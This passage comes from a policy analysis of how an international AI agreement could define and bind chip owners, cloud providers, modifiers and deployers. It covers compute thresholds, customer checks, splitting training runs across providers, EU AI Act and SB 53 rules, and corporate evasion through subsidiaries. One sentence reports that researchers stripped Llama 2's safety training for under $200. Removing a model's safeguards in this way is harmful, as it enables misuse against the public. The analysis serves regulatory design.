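At that rate the cluster would take 18 days to reach 10^22, where the draft starts to require approval, six months to reach the 10^23 ceiling for older models, and five years to reach the 10^24 ceiling for new runs. The owner of a cluster just below the threshold could therefore break the two lower limits within months without any monitoring, but would need years to break the highest one.

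According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Many universities, banks and start-ups can afford that. If Firm F, the hospital group, bought three eight-chip servers to run Firm E's product on its own premises, it would own a covered chip cluster without training anything.

The number of small owners is hard to estimate, but a calculation with invented figures gives some idea of the scale. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and 1% of them were in small clusters averaging 50 each, there would be 4,000 such clusters. Inspecting each one annually would take 16 visits every working day. By comparison, the OPCW inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. The draft reduces the number of sites to inspect by prohibiting clusters of this size outside monitored facilities, but Firm F would then have to move its servers or rent computing instead.

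The threshold would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To offset that, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. This is one reason they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

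President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold for reporting a cluster at 10^20 operations a second, with fast networking, which is about 6,300 times the MIRI threshold. Firm D's chips have a combined peak of 9.9×10^19, so they would fall 1% short even if they were all in one cluster. But an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the order did not specify which to count. Counting 8-bit operations would put Firm D well over the threshold. The MIRI draft avoids this ambiguity by tying its unit to 16-bit operations.

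An agreement concerned only with runs above 10^26 operations doesn't need a 16-chip threshold. An owner of 1,000 H100-equivalents would take eight years to reach 10^26, so the agreement could exempt owners of that size from everything except a duty to report resales.

### Checking who the customer is

The United States has mostly tried a different trigger, the customer's nationality. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing on which customers can run their own software. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) gives the details:

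1. The company would collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet address.
2. It would verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign person who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it.
3. It would tell the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks.
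4. It would make its foreign resellers check their customers too.

In the third step, "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable. An authority could infer knowledge if a company had deliberately avoided the facts, so Firm D could not have protected itself by doing so. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* points out that the cloud companies would themselves have had to judge whether a customer might be training such a model.

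The proposal left wide gaps because American companies did not have to verify American customers, and the duties did not apply to their foreign subsidiaries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to check only customers that use enough computing for the most advanced models, but to include American customers.

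The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalising the rule, and President Trump then rescinded the order behind its AI-reporting requirement. Attention moved to export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department still did not treat cloud computing as an export (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), so a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy.

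On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let the department require licences for remote access. The bill covers access by a foreign person over a network "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a lower bar than the 2024 proposal's "knowledge" standard. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, supports the idea but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The House bill had still not passed the Senate in mid-November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

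In June, two members of the House introduced a milder bill that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse but not require them to (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). A company that rents out chips has little reason to volunteer information about a large customer.

The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for Congress. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, ABP Live reports. According to HeadTopics' *Trump administration restricts remote access to US AI chips*, the rule took effect immediately and requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia to identify the end users. It also adds case-by-case licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. HeadTopics compiles its articles partly with AI, so these details are less certain than the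 rule's existence.

A customer's nationality is the wrong trigger for checks under an AI safety agreement. If Firm C and Firm D were both American, Firm C could have rented enough computing for its run of 1.5×10^26 operations without triggering any of these customer checks. In an agreement between many states, every customer is foreign to most of the parties. The rules on owner verification, reseller checks and deliberate ignorance would still be useful if the amount of computing triggered them instead.

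### One training run, four providers

At 40% utilisation, Firm D's 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4×10^19 operations a second. A customer that rented all of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If providers had to report any customer that reached 10^26 operations, Firm D would have to report this one.

Suppose the customer instead did a quarter of the training with Firm D, saved the unfinished model and continued with three other providers in turn. Each provider would run 2.5×10^25 operations, and none would have to report. Moving the model is easy, since one with a trillion weights, plus the data needed to resume training, might take up 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about three hours. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, where someone splits a large payment to keep each part below the amount that a bank must report.

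A lower threshold is the simplest remedy. At 2×10^25 operations, all four providers would report the customer, but it could then split its work among ten providers and perform 10^25 operations with each. A low threshold would also cover companies that train no models. A customer that used 2,000 H100-equivalents for a year only to answer users' questions would perform about 2.5×10^25 operations.

Providers can also look at the rate of use. A customer needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents at once to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. If it rented 100,000 from each of the four providers in turn, for a week each, every provider would see that the customer had enough capacity for a reportable run. The customer could stay below that rate by using 25,000 chips at each provider simultaneously, but the sites would then have to exchange data throughout training, which is slower and more conspicuous than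 moving one file from one provider to the next.

Another remedy is to have the customer declare what it is training and which other providers it is using. This takes little effort, and a provider can check the declaration against its own records, but no single provider can disprove a false statement about the other three. Declarations are still worth having because a false one can be an offence in itself, which is easier to prove than the full size of a secret run.

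Pooled reports deal with the problem most directly. If all four providers report to one authority, it can add up the figures and get 10^26. But the authority would then hold a database showing how much computing every large developer uses, which competitors and foreign governments would like to see. If providers shared the figures with one another, Google's cloud business could learn about the developers that compete with Google's own models. Foreign customers might also fear that the authority would pass the data to its government's intelligence services. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used surveillance law to order Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts.

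The clause below combines these remedies:

> 1. A Compute provider must verify the identity and owners of any customer that uses more than 10^25 operations within 90 days, and report the amount to the Authority within seven days.
> 2. The customer must declare whether it is training a model and which other Compute providers it is using for that model.
> 3. The Authority adds up the amounts reported for each customer and its affiliates. It may not disclose the reports to other Compute providers.
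> 4. A company that uses its own chips must report as if it were its own customer.

A customer using all of Firm D's chips would cross the threshold in three days. Even if Firm D then took the full seven days to report, about two-thirds of a 29-day run would remain. A customer that spread its use over the whole 90 days would need about 3,200 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the clause would not affect a student or a small start-up. It would cover some large deployers that train nothing, but their declaration could be one line long. A developer could still stay under the threshold by splitting its use among eleven providers, but each would have to be able to supply thousands of chips, and paragraph 2 would not excuse the developer if one of them happened to report it.

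### Providers that supply themselves

The main argument for binding compute providers is that there are few of them and they are hard to hide. Banks already identify customers and report suspicious payments, and Heim and colleagues note that far fewer companies than banks can supply computing for the most advanced models. The EU publishes a list of technology suppliers that are critical to its financial sector. If Firm D's chips were H100s, they would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and the firm could not move them to another country over a weekend. Firm D can also cut off a customer immediately, whereas a court order against a developer may take months.

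Duties on providers also reach developers that revenue and spending tests miss, since whoever rents chips to Firm C knows how many it uses.

A provider may know the size of a job without knowing its purpose. If the penalties for missing a dangerous run are severe, Firm D will report everything or turn away customers it does not understand. If they are light, it has a commercial reason to accept an implausible declaration from its largest customer. Duties based on measured quantities, such as chips, hours and operations, avoid much of this problem because Firm D can meet them without guessing what a model is for.

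The more serious objection is that many leading developers own the computing hardware they use or have close financial ties to the company that supplies it. Google and Meta, for example, train models in their own data centres. Under paragraph 4 of the clause they would have to report on themselves, so the authority would hear from the same company twice. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer and a provider with shared interests have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licensing providers under rules that keep them independent of their customers.

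Chip designers and electricity suppliers see the least of what a developer does, but they can help the authority check its declarations. Suppose Firm A built its own data centre. No cloud seller would see its training runs, but the chip designer would know that it had delivered 100,000 chips, and the electricity supplier would know that the site was running near full power. The authority could then calculate that Firm A had enough capacity for about 1.2×10^27 operations a year at 40% utilisation. If Firm A had declared a single run of 3×10^26, the authority could ask how it had used the rest. For this purpose, chip designers need only report large deliveries to a register, which the authority can keep confidential so that attackers can't use it to find sites.

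## Covering deployers and companies that modify models

Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, but any organisation can be a deployer. Banks, schools, hospitals and one-person businesses all use AI. Nobody has a full list of deployers, and one would go out of date within days because an employee can start using a new AI product in an afternoon and drop it a week later.

Most deployers also can't inspect the models they use. Firm F, the hospital group, sees the answers Firm E's product gives but not the training behind them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users generally have little ability to detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training. An agreement that binds deployers therefore needs a test a hospital can use to determine whether it is covered, and duties it can carry out without inspecting the model.

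### How a deployer becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained program, from a system, which is the product built around it. A provider develops and markets either one, while a deployer only uses a system. The definition of provider reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* also covers anyone who puts a system into service under their own name, so a hospital that builds a scheduling tool for its own wards could be a provider.

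Firm E is the provider of the system it sells, and Firm F is a deployer. For high-risk systems, a category that includes software for choosing job applicants or prioritising emergency patients, these roles can change. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, Firm F would become the provider if it did any of the following:

- put its own name on Firm E's high-risk product, although a contract could allocate the duties differently;
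- substantially modified a high-risk product that remained high-risk afterwards;
- gave an ordinary product a high-risk purpose, for instance by using a letter-writing assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first.

A change of purpose is the easiest of these to make by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software.) A personnel department could do this with a general-purpose assistant it already has, without training a model.

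Once Firm F becomes the provider, Firm E is no longer the provider of that system, but it must give Firm F technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. Firm E is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers have an incentive to put this restriction in their contracts, and Firm F would then have to meet a provider's duties without Firm E's documentation.

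The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 limit a similar tactic. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider can't rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes those uses.

The high-risk rules start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Some simpler duties for deployers began on 2 August 2026. For example, deployers must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake, as The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* reports. Firm F can do that without knowing how Firm A trained the underlying model.

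### Firm E and the one-third rule

Firm E is the provider of its product but may not be the provider of the modified model inside it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier normally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if its modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

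Firm A used 3×10^26 operations, so the threshold is 10^26. Firm E added 4×10^25, about 13% of Firm A's total, which is well below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and even then they have to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

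The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of extra training data takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat similar modifications differently. But the relative threshold has an odd result for Firm E. If it had used 4×10^25 operations to train a new model from scratch, that model would have been presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act. Because it started from a much more powerful model, it has no obligations as a model provider.

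The outcome also depends on whether Firm E can find out or estimate the original compute. If it can't, the guidelines replace the usual threshold with a third of the relevant threshold in the Act. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. Firm E's run used twelve times that, so Firm E would become the provider. Firm A could spare its customers this problem by publishing the original compute.

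Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who must make sure that a modification below the threshold complies. Firm A's documentation describes the model as Firm A released it, and perhaps nobody has to update that documentation after Firm E changes the model. Repeated modifications also raise the question of whether to add their compute together. If Firm E fine-tuned the model three times, with 4×10^25 operations each time, each run would use 13% of the original compute, but the total would be 40%.

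Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A company that did the same to Firm A's model would use far less than one third of the compute used to train it.

### Two readings of SB 53

California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and later modifications together. Its definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, refers to "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The law does not specify whether the same company must also have carried out the original run.

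On the broad reading, the compute used to train the original model counts even if another company trained it. Firm E's model therefore totals 3×10^26 + 4×10^25 = 3.4×10^26 operations, which is over the 10^26 threshold and makes Firm E a frontier developer. Acheson and Epstein (2025), in *California SB 53*, lean toward this reading when they advise companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative compute, but they don't discuss a company that starts from someone else's model.

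The narrow reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which concerns the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Firm E itself used only 4×10^25 operations. On this view, the cumulative count is there to stop Firm A from treating its own fine-tuning as separate from its main run.

The narrow reading seems more sensible, because the size of the modification hardly matters under the broad reading. Firm A's model is already over the threshold, so a student who fine-tuned it on one graphics card could become a frontier developer. The word "material" might exclude trivial changes, but courts would have to decide which changes are trivial. Under the narrow reading, however, a well-funded modifier could make the model considerably more dangerous without having any duties under California's law.

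The choice of reading has limited consequences for Firm E. On the broad reading, it would have the law's lower-tier duties, including reporting a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. But Acheson and Epstein explain that the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to *large* frontier developers, and that only the Attorney General can sue for them. If Firm E and its affiliates had revenue of $500 million or less, it would face no such penalty on either reading. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, and this is the official route to clearer wording.

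| Rule | Operations counted | Threshold | Is Firm E responsible for the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | 4×10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown and impossible to estimate | 4×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 | Yes |
| SB 53, broad reading | 3.4×10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
| SB 53, narrow reading | 4×10^25 | 10^26 | No |

An agreement could avoid these uncertainties with a fixed figure for the modifier's own work and a separate rule for safeguards:

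> 1. A Modifier of a covered Developer's model owes a Developer's duties for the modified version if (a) it used more than 10^25 operations in total, across successive runs, to train that model further; or (b) it removed or weakened the model's safeguards against misuse and makes the result available to others.
> 2. These duties cover the changes and their effects. The original Developer keeps its duties for the model it released.

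Firm E meets paragraph 1(a), but a student would not, because 10^25 operations cost around $14 million. Paragraph 1(b) would cover individuals who publish stripped-down versions anonymously. An authority may never find these individuals, but the paragraph would still give the websites that store those versions a clear reason to remove them.

### In-house models, hosts and agents

A definition that depends on release can exclude a developer that uses its model only internally. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so Firm C does not deploy the model it keeps for research. The law's definition of catastrophic risk does cover a developer's own "use" of a model, but Firm C would have to send risk summaries to the state, normally every three months, only if it counted as Firm A's affiliate.

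The EU goes further by covering some internal use. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company can count as placing a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Firm C's research probably meets neither condition. But if Firm C used the model to choose among job applicants in Paris, it would affect their rights and could become a provider without selling anything.

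Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the company's other software, strategies and staff, which a rule about the model alone would not cover. The EU's test might not cover this case either, if the company traded only its own money. An agreement meant to address such risks should define a deployer as anyone who uses a model, "including in its own research, trading or operations".

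A host makes a model available without having trained or changed it. Suppose Firm D loads Firm A's open-weight model onto its chips and charges customers for each question they send. Firm D "deploys" the model under SB 53, but it has no duties as a frontier developer because it hasn't trained any models. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. That makes sense when the repository only stores files, but the same reasoning may not apply to Firm D, which runs the model.

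Firm D can also notice misuse more easily than Firm A. When it runs the model for customers instead of renting them chips, their requests pass through its software, so it can filter them and close accounts. Firm A, which has published the weights, sees none of this traffic. An agreement could require hosts to check for a short list of serious misuses, such as help with biological weapons, while a repository would only have to remove versions that the authority identified. Monitoring by hosts reduces customers' privacy, which is a particular concern if the customer is a hospital, and a determined customer can avoid it by running the weights on its own machines.

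Companies that operate agents for many customers are even harder to classify. Suppose Firm E sells an agent that works inside Firm F's appointment system, an insurer's claims portal and a pharmacy's ordering software. Each customer uses the agent under its own authority and so looks like a deployer. But Firm E runs the agent, can change its behaviour overnight and is the only company that sees what it does across all customers. If the agent places one strange order at each of 400 pharmacies, only Firm E could see the pattern, because each pharmacy would see a single mistake.

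Mondaq reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, if several linked systems or agents together influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as one system, so that nobody can avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a product into parts. This would settle how to classify the combined system but not which company is responsible for it. A workable division would make Firm E responsible for monitoring and stopping the agent, and each customer responsible for deciding what the agent may access in its own systems. Firm F would then be at fault if it let an appointments agent change prescriptions, and Firm E would be at fault if it ignored warnings from several customers.

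### Binding Firm F by law or by licence

An agreement can bind Firm F directly through a size test, such as a number of employees, or a sector test, such as running a hospital. It can instead require the companies above Firm F in the supply chain to pass duties down. Firm A's licence would then require Firm E to include certain terms in its contracts with customers, including Firm F.

Under a direct duty, a public authority can inspect Firm F and fine it, but there are too many deployers for one authority to supervise. The EU's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, began using its new powers in August 2026. It sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One office can write to that many developers,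 but not to every hospital in Europe. National authorities have to supervise most other AI systems.

A licence or contract is normally enforced by the other party to it. Firm E can cut off Firm F's access or sue it, but would lose a customer by doing so. Firm A usually has no contract with Firm F, and neither the authority nor an injured patient can normally enforce a term that Firm A and Firm E agreed between themselves. An agreement could partly fix these problems by making Firm E liable if it knowingly keeps supplying a customer that breaks the terms, much as the Bangladesh Accord made brands answerable for their factories.

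| Route | Who can act against Firm F | What they can do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct duty by size or sector | National authority | Inspect, order changes, fine | Too many deployers to supervise closely |
| Firm E's customer contract | Firm E | End the service, sue | Firm E wants to keep the customer |
| Firm A's open-weight licence | Firm A, if the licence binds Firm F | Sue | Firm A cannot withdraw the weights |

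EU law already requires some of this paperwork. Model providers must include acceptable-use policies in the documents they give to companies building on their models, although open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. This requirement exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. If Firm E's product were high-risk, Firm A would need a written agreement with Firm E, even though Firm E could have downloaded the weights without telling anyone.

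Licence terms lose force once weights are public because users download their own copies. If Firm A offered the model only through its own servers, it could close the account of anyone who broke the rules. After publication, it doesn't know who has copies and can't switch them off. Someone can repost the weights without the licence, and a company that downloads the reposted copy may never have agreed to any terms. Firm A could try to rely on copyright instead, but it is legally uncertain whether copyright protects numbers that a computer produced automatically in training, and even a successful lawsuit would come after the harm.

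Firm A could try to stay in contact with users by requiring commercial ones to register and pay. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that charging for commercial use disqualifies a model from the EU's open-source exemptions. So does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the purpose is strictly security. The three invented developers can't use the exemptions anyway, because each of their models is above 10^25 operations and the exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

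Licence terms are therefore useful where the supplier keeps control of the model, as Firm E does if it runs its product on its own servers. For open weights, the agreement has to bind hosts, modifiers and deployers directly.

### Texas' HB 1709 and the burden on users

Ball and Ramakrishnan use Texas' HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025, to argue against broad rules on use. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance, healthcare and other services. It defined a "decision" so broadly that the term might have covered many small choices made before the final one. A company might have needed an assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement, or if it used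 a language model to help write the job description.

As a hypothetical example, if an agreement covered 10,000 deployers with five regulated uses each, and each use took 40 hours to assess, the total would be 2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. Much of that time would go to technical questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan think even AI researchers might struggle to answer. They also expect companies to respond by moving decisions about AI up to senior management, which would discourage the small experiments through which a new technology spreads.

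The case is weaker for the smallest firms than their example of a small business hiring one employee suggests, because by their own account the bill exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small. The burden would have fallen mainly on medium-sized companies, which have some administrative staff but rarely an AI specialist. Texas later enacted a much narrower law, HB 149.

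The reply to this argument is that some harms appear only in use. Bommasani and colleagues write that even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and recommend a system for reporting adverse events after release. Suppose Firm E's product performs well in tests but underestimates how ill patients are when their notes are translated from another language. Firm A has never seen such notes, and Firm E may have tested only on notes originally written in English. Doctors at Firm F would be the first people able to notice the error. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be justified, and that impact assessments could be reasonable when an insurer or bank uses AI to decide claims or loans.

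Reporting harm takes far less work than predicting it for every possible use. Firm F could owe three duties: to use the product for its stated purpose, to have a qualified person review decisions about patients, and to report serious incidents to Firm E and the health regulator. Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators may be able to act on such reports under existing powers. A sector test suits these duties better than a size test, because a faulty product can injure a patient in a small clinic as easily as in a large hospital, and health regulators already know where the clinics are.

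## Preventing evasion through subsidiaries, mergers and relocation

A company named in an agreement can try to avoid its duties by acting through another company that is not named. If the agreement instead covers companies above a threshold, a company can stay just below it. Evidence of such avoidance comes from export controls, labour law and tax law, though mostly from industries with far more companies than AI.

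### Huawei, Sugon and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List identifies foreign companies and other bodies that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. A committee of officials adds a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so a listed company can't expect to get off the list quickly.

Until September 2025, a listing did not cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries unless the department listed them too. When the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this, it explained in the Federal Register (2025) that the old approach let listed companies keep buying through new foreign companies, and that BIS frequently had to publish new rules just to add affiliates. For Huawei, this took more than a year. The department listed the company and 68 affiliates in May 2019, 46 more affiliates that August and another 38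 in August 2020.

A listed company's staff can also found a new company that is not listed. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former executives of Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker listed in 2019, had founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. The department did not list Nettrix until March 2025.

The 2025 Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. It took effect on 29 September 2025. Six weeks later, after a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended it for a year (*Bureau of Industry and Security*, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule was in force too briefly to show whether it reduces evasion.

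All this evidence comes from individual cases. They show that listed companies and their staff can work through unlisted companies, but not how often this happens, because successful evasion tends to stay hidden.

### French firms with 49 employees

The evidence on thresholds is better because economists can count the firms on each side of a legal limit. In France, firms with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and prepare a formal plan before large layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using official data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Without the rules, one would expect almost as many firms with 50 employees as with 49. In 2000, about 400 manufacturing firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50. The economists estimated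 that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

Some of those firms may have misreported their size. Other French researchers found a much smaller gap in payroll records than in tax returns, where firms stated their own headcount. This matters for AI because developers also report their own training compute.

Revenue limits produce similar behaviour. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found in 2018 that Spanish firms clustered just below €6 million of reported revenue, the point at which a special tax unit began to monitor them.

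These studies carry over only partly to AI. They look for clusters among thousands of firms, and five or ten developers are too few to form a visible one. A developer that stops at 9.9×10^25 operations may also fall behind its rivals, whereas a French firm gives up little by not hiring a fiftieth worker.

From 2010, US law put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. New York Community Bank kept its assets slightly below that threshold for several years and told investors it was doing so. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold, and the bank's assets passed $50 billion the same year. A large company may therefore hold back its growth if the duties are expensive enough.

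On balance, a bare list of names is easier to evade than a criterion such as a compute threshold. Registering a new company costs a few hundred dollars, while staying below a threshold may mean building a weaker model. But a criterion gives every company near the threshold a reason to evade it, including some that nobody would have thought to name. Heavier duties also create a stronger motive for evasion. Being on the Entity List can cut a company off from essential parts, which is a much stronger motive than having to publish a safety framework. A ban on large training runs would create a motive at least as strong as the Entity List does.

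### Whether Firm C counts as part of Firm A

The usual remedy for evasion through subsidiaries is to count a company and its affiliates together. If Firm A divided its $6 billion of AI research spending equally among seven wholly owned subsidiaries, each would spend about $860 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. Their combined spending would still be $6 billion.

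SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute, because its definitions, as published on Counsel Stack, apply the compute test to "the person" who trained the model. If one subsidiary trained a model with 6×10^25 operations and a sister company trained it further with another 6×10^25, the total would be 1.2×10^26. Under a literal reading, neither company would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer, whatever the group's revenue.

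*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer so that it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. The definition therefore covers companies that work together as partners even if neither owns shares in the other.

Firm C is harder because Firm A owns only 40% of it. The main tests give different results:

| Test | Source | Does it tie Firm C to Firm A? |
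| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership of at least 50% | BIS Affiliates Rule | No |
| Control, with no percentage | SB 53 | Depends on who else has power over Firm C |
| At least 25% of a class of voting shares | US law on bank holding companies | Yes, if Firm A's shares carry votes |
| Formal partnership to develop a model | Casper and colleagues | Yes, if there is one |

National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the Affiliates Rule is based on ownership, not control. The rule adds up the stakes of different listed parties. If Firm A was listed and owned 40% of Firm C, the rule would not cover Firm C, but it would if Firm B was also listed and bought another 10%. The rule also counts ownership through intermediate companies. If Firm A owned half of a holding company that owned half of a developer, the rule would cover the developer, even though Firm A's economic share was only 25%.

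The United States listed Inspur Group, another large Chinese server maker, in 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until two years later. A 50% rule alone would not have covered the group's main server business, because Inspur Group held only about a third of it.

BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a "red flag", which obliges the exporter to investigate further. It can also individually list an affiliate that is less than 50% owned by listed entities. The Affiliates Rule does not apply to American companies, even those wholly owned by listed entities, and an AI agreement should not copy that exemption.

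Outsiders can apply a percentage threshold if the ownership records are accurate, but an owner can avoid it by selling or giving away just enough shares. Reuters reported that in March 2022, the day before the EU sanctioned the Russian industrialist Andrey Melnichenko, his wife replaced him as beneficiary of the trust that held his fertiliser and coal companies. The EU sanctioned her three months later.

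A control test depends on who can decide what the company does. If the other 60% of Firm C belonged to one investor, Firm A's 40% might give it little power. If that 60% were spread among hundreds of investors and only 75% of all shares voted at a meeting, Firm A would have 40 ÷ 75, or 53%, of the votes cast. Firm A might also have power over Firm C because it appoints the directors or supplies all the chips. If Firm A controlled Firm C, Firm C would be in SB 53's upper tier.

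An agreement can presume that an investor controls a company if its stake exceeds a low percentage, and let the company rebut the presumption. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, so a 25% threshold would have triggered the presumption. OpenAI could have responded that its non-profit foundation appoints the board. Without a right to rebut, the rule would treat large investors as controlling owners even when they were not.

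### Sham companies and avoidance clauses

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other tools that courts can use when a company exists only on paper. A court can "pierce the veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owner. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. US labour law has an "integrated enterprise" test, based on shared operations, management, control of staff and ownership.

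These remedies are slow and uncertain. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American veil-piercing cases found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them, and never held the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable. The study included only cases that somebody had thought worth litigating. An affiliate clause avoids most of this work because the authority doesn't need to show that a subsidiary is a sham.

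An anti-avoidance clause covers schemes that the drafter did not foresee. Under EU tax law, for example, authorities disregard an arrangement that is not genuine if one of its main purposes is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the law's aim. A similar clause could let an authority treat Firm A's seven research subsidiaries as one company if the split had no commercial or scientific reason.

General anti-avoidance clauses make the law less predictable. A developer may put a project in a separate company to attract investors, and an authority could mistake that for avoidance. The authority should therefore use the clause only where the specific rules fail, and should have to give reasons that an independent tribunal can review.

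### xAI, SpaceX and the name on the accord

The head of xAI signed the White House Accord in September 2026, but the government's account of the December meeting listed SpaceX. The natural guess is that SpaceX bought xAI in between. In fact the merger came first:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February | A filing in Nevada completes SpaceX's merger with xAI, and public records list SpaceX as "managing member" of X.AI Holdings |
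| May | Elon Musk writes that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" |
| July | xAI's account on X announces the new name, SpaceXAI |
| 29 September | The head of xAI signs the Accord |
| 3 December | The White House lists SpaceX among the companies at its meeting on the Accord |

BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026) gives the merger details, Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means* reports Musk's statement, and Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports the change of name. Neither a post nor a new brand dissolves a legal entity, so none of this establishes whether xAI still existed as a company when its head signed.

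Who made the promise depends on whether xAI was a separate company at the time. If it was, and it was the signatory, its parent SpaceX was not automatically bound and could have moved the work to another subsidiary. If SpaceX had already absorbed the company, "xAI" was only a name for part of SpaceX, and it makes sense to read the promise as SpaceX's.

A successor clause passes a party's duties to whoever takes over its business. Even without one, the law usually transfers contracts and debts to the surviving company in an ordinary merger. A buyer that takes only the assets normally doesn't take on the debts, with exceptions for fraud and for a new company that merely continues the old one. The Accord is a voluntary pledge, so these rules may not apply to it.

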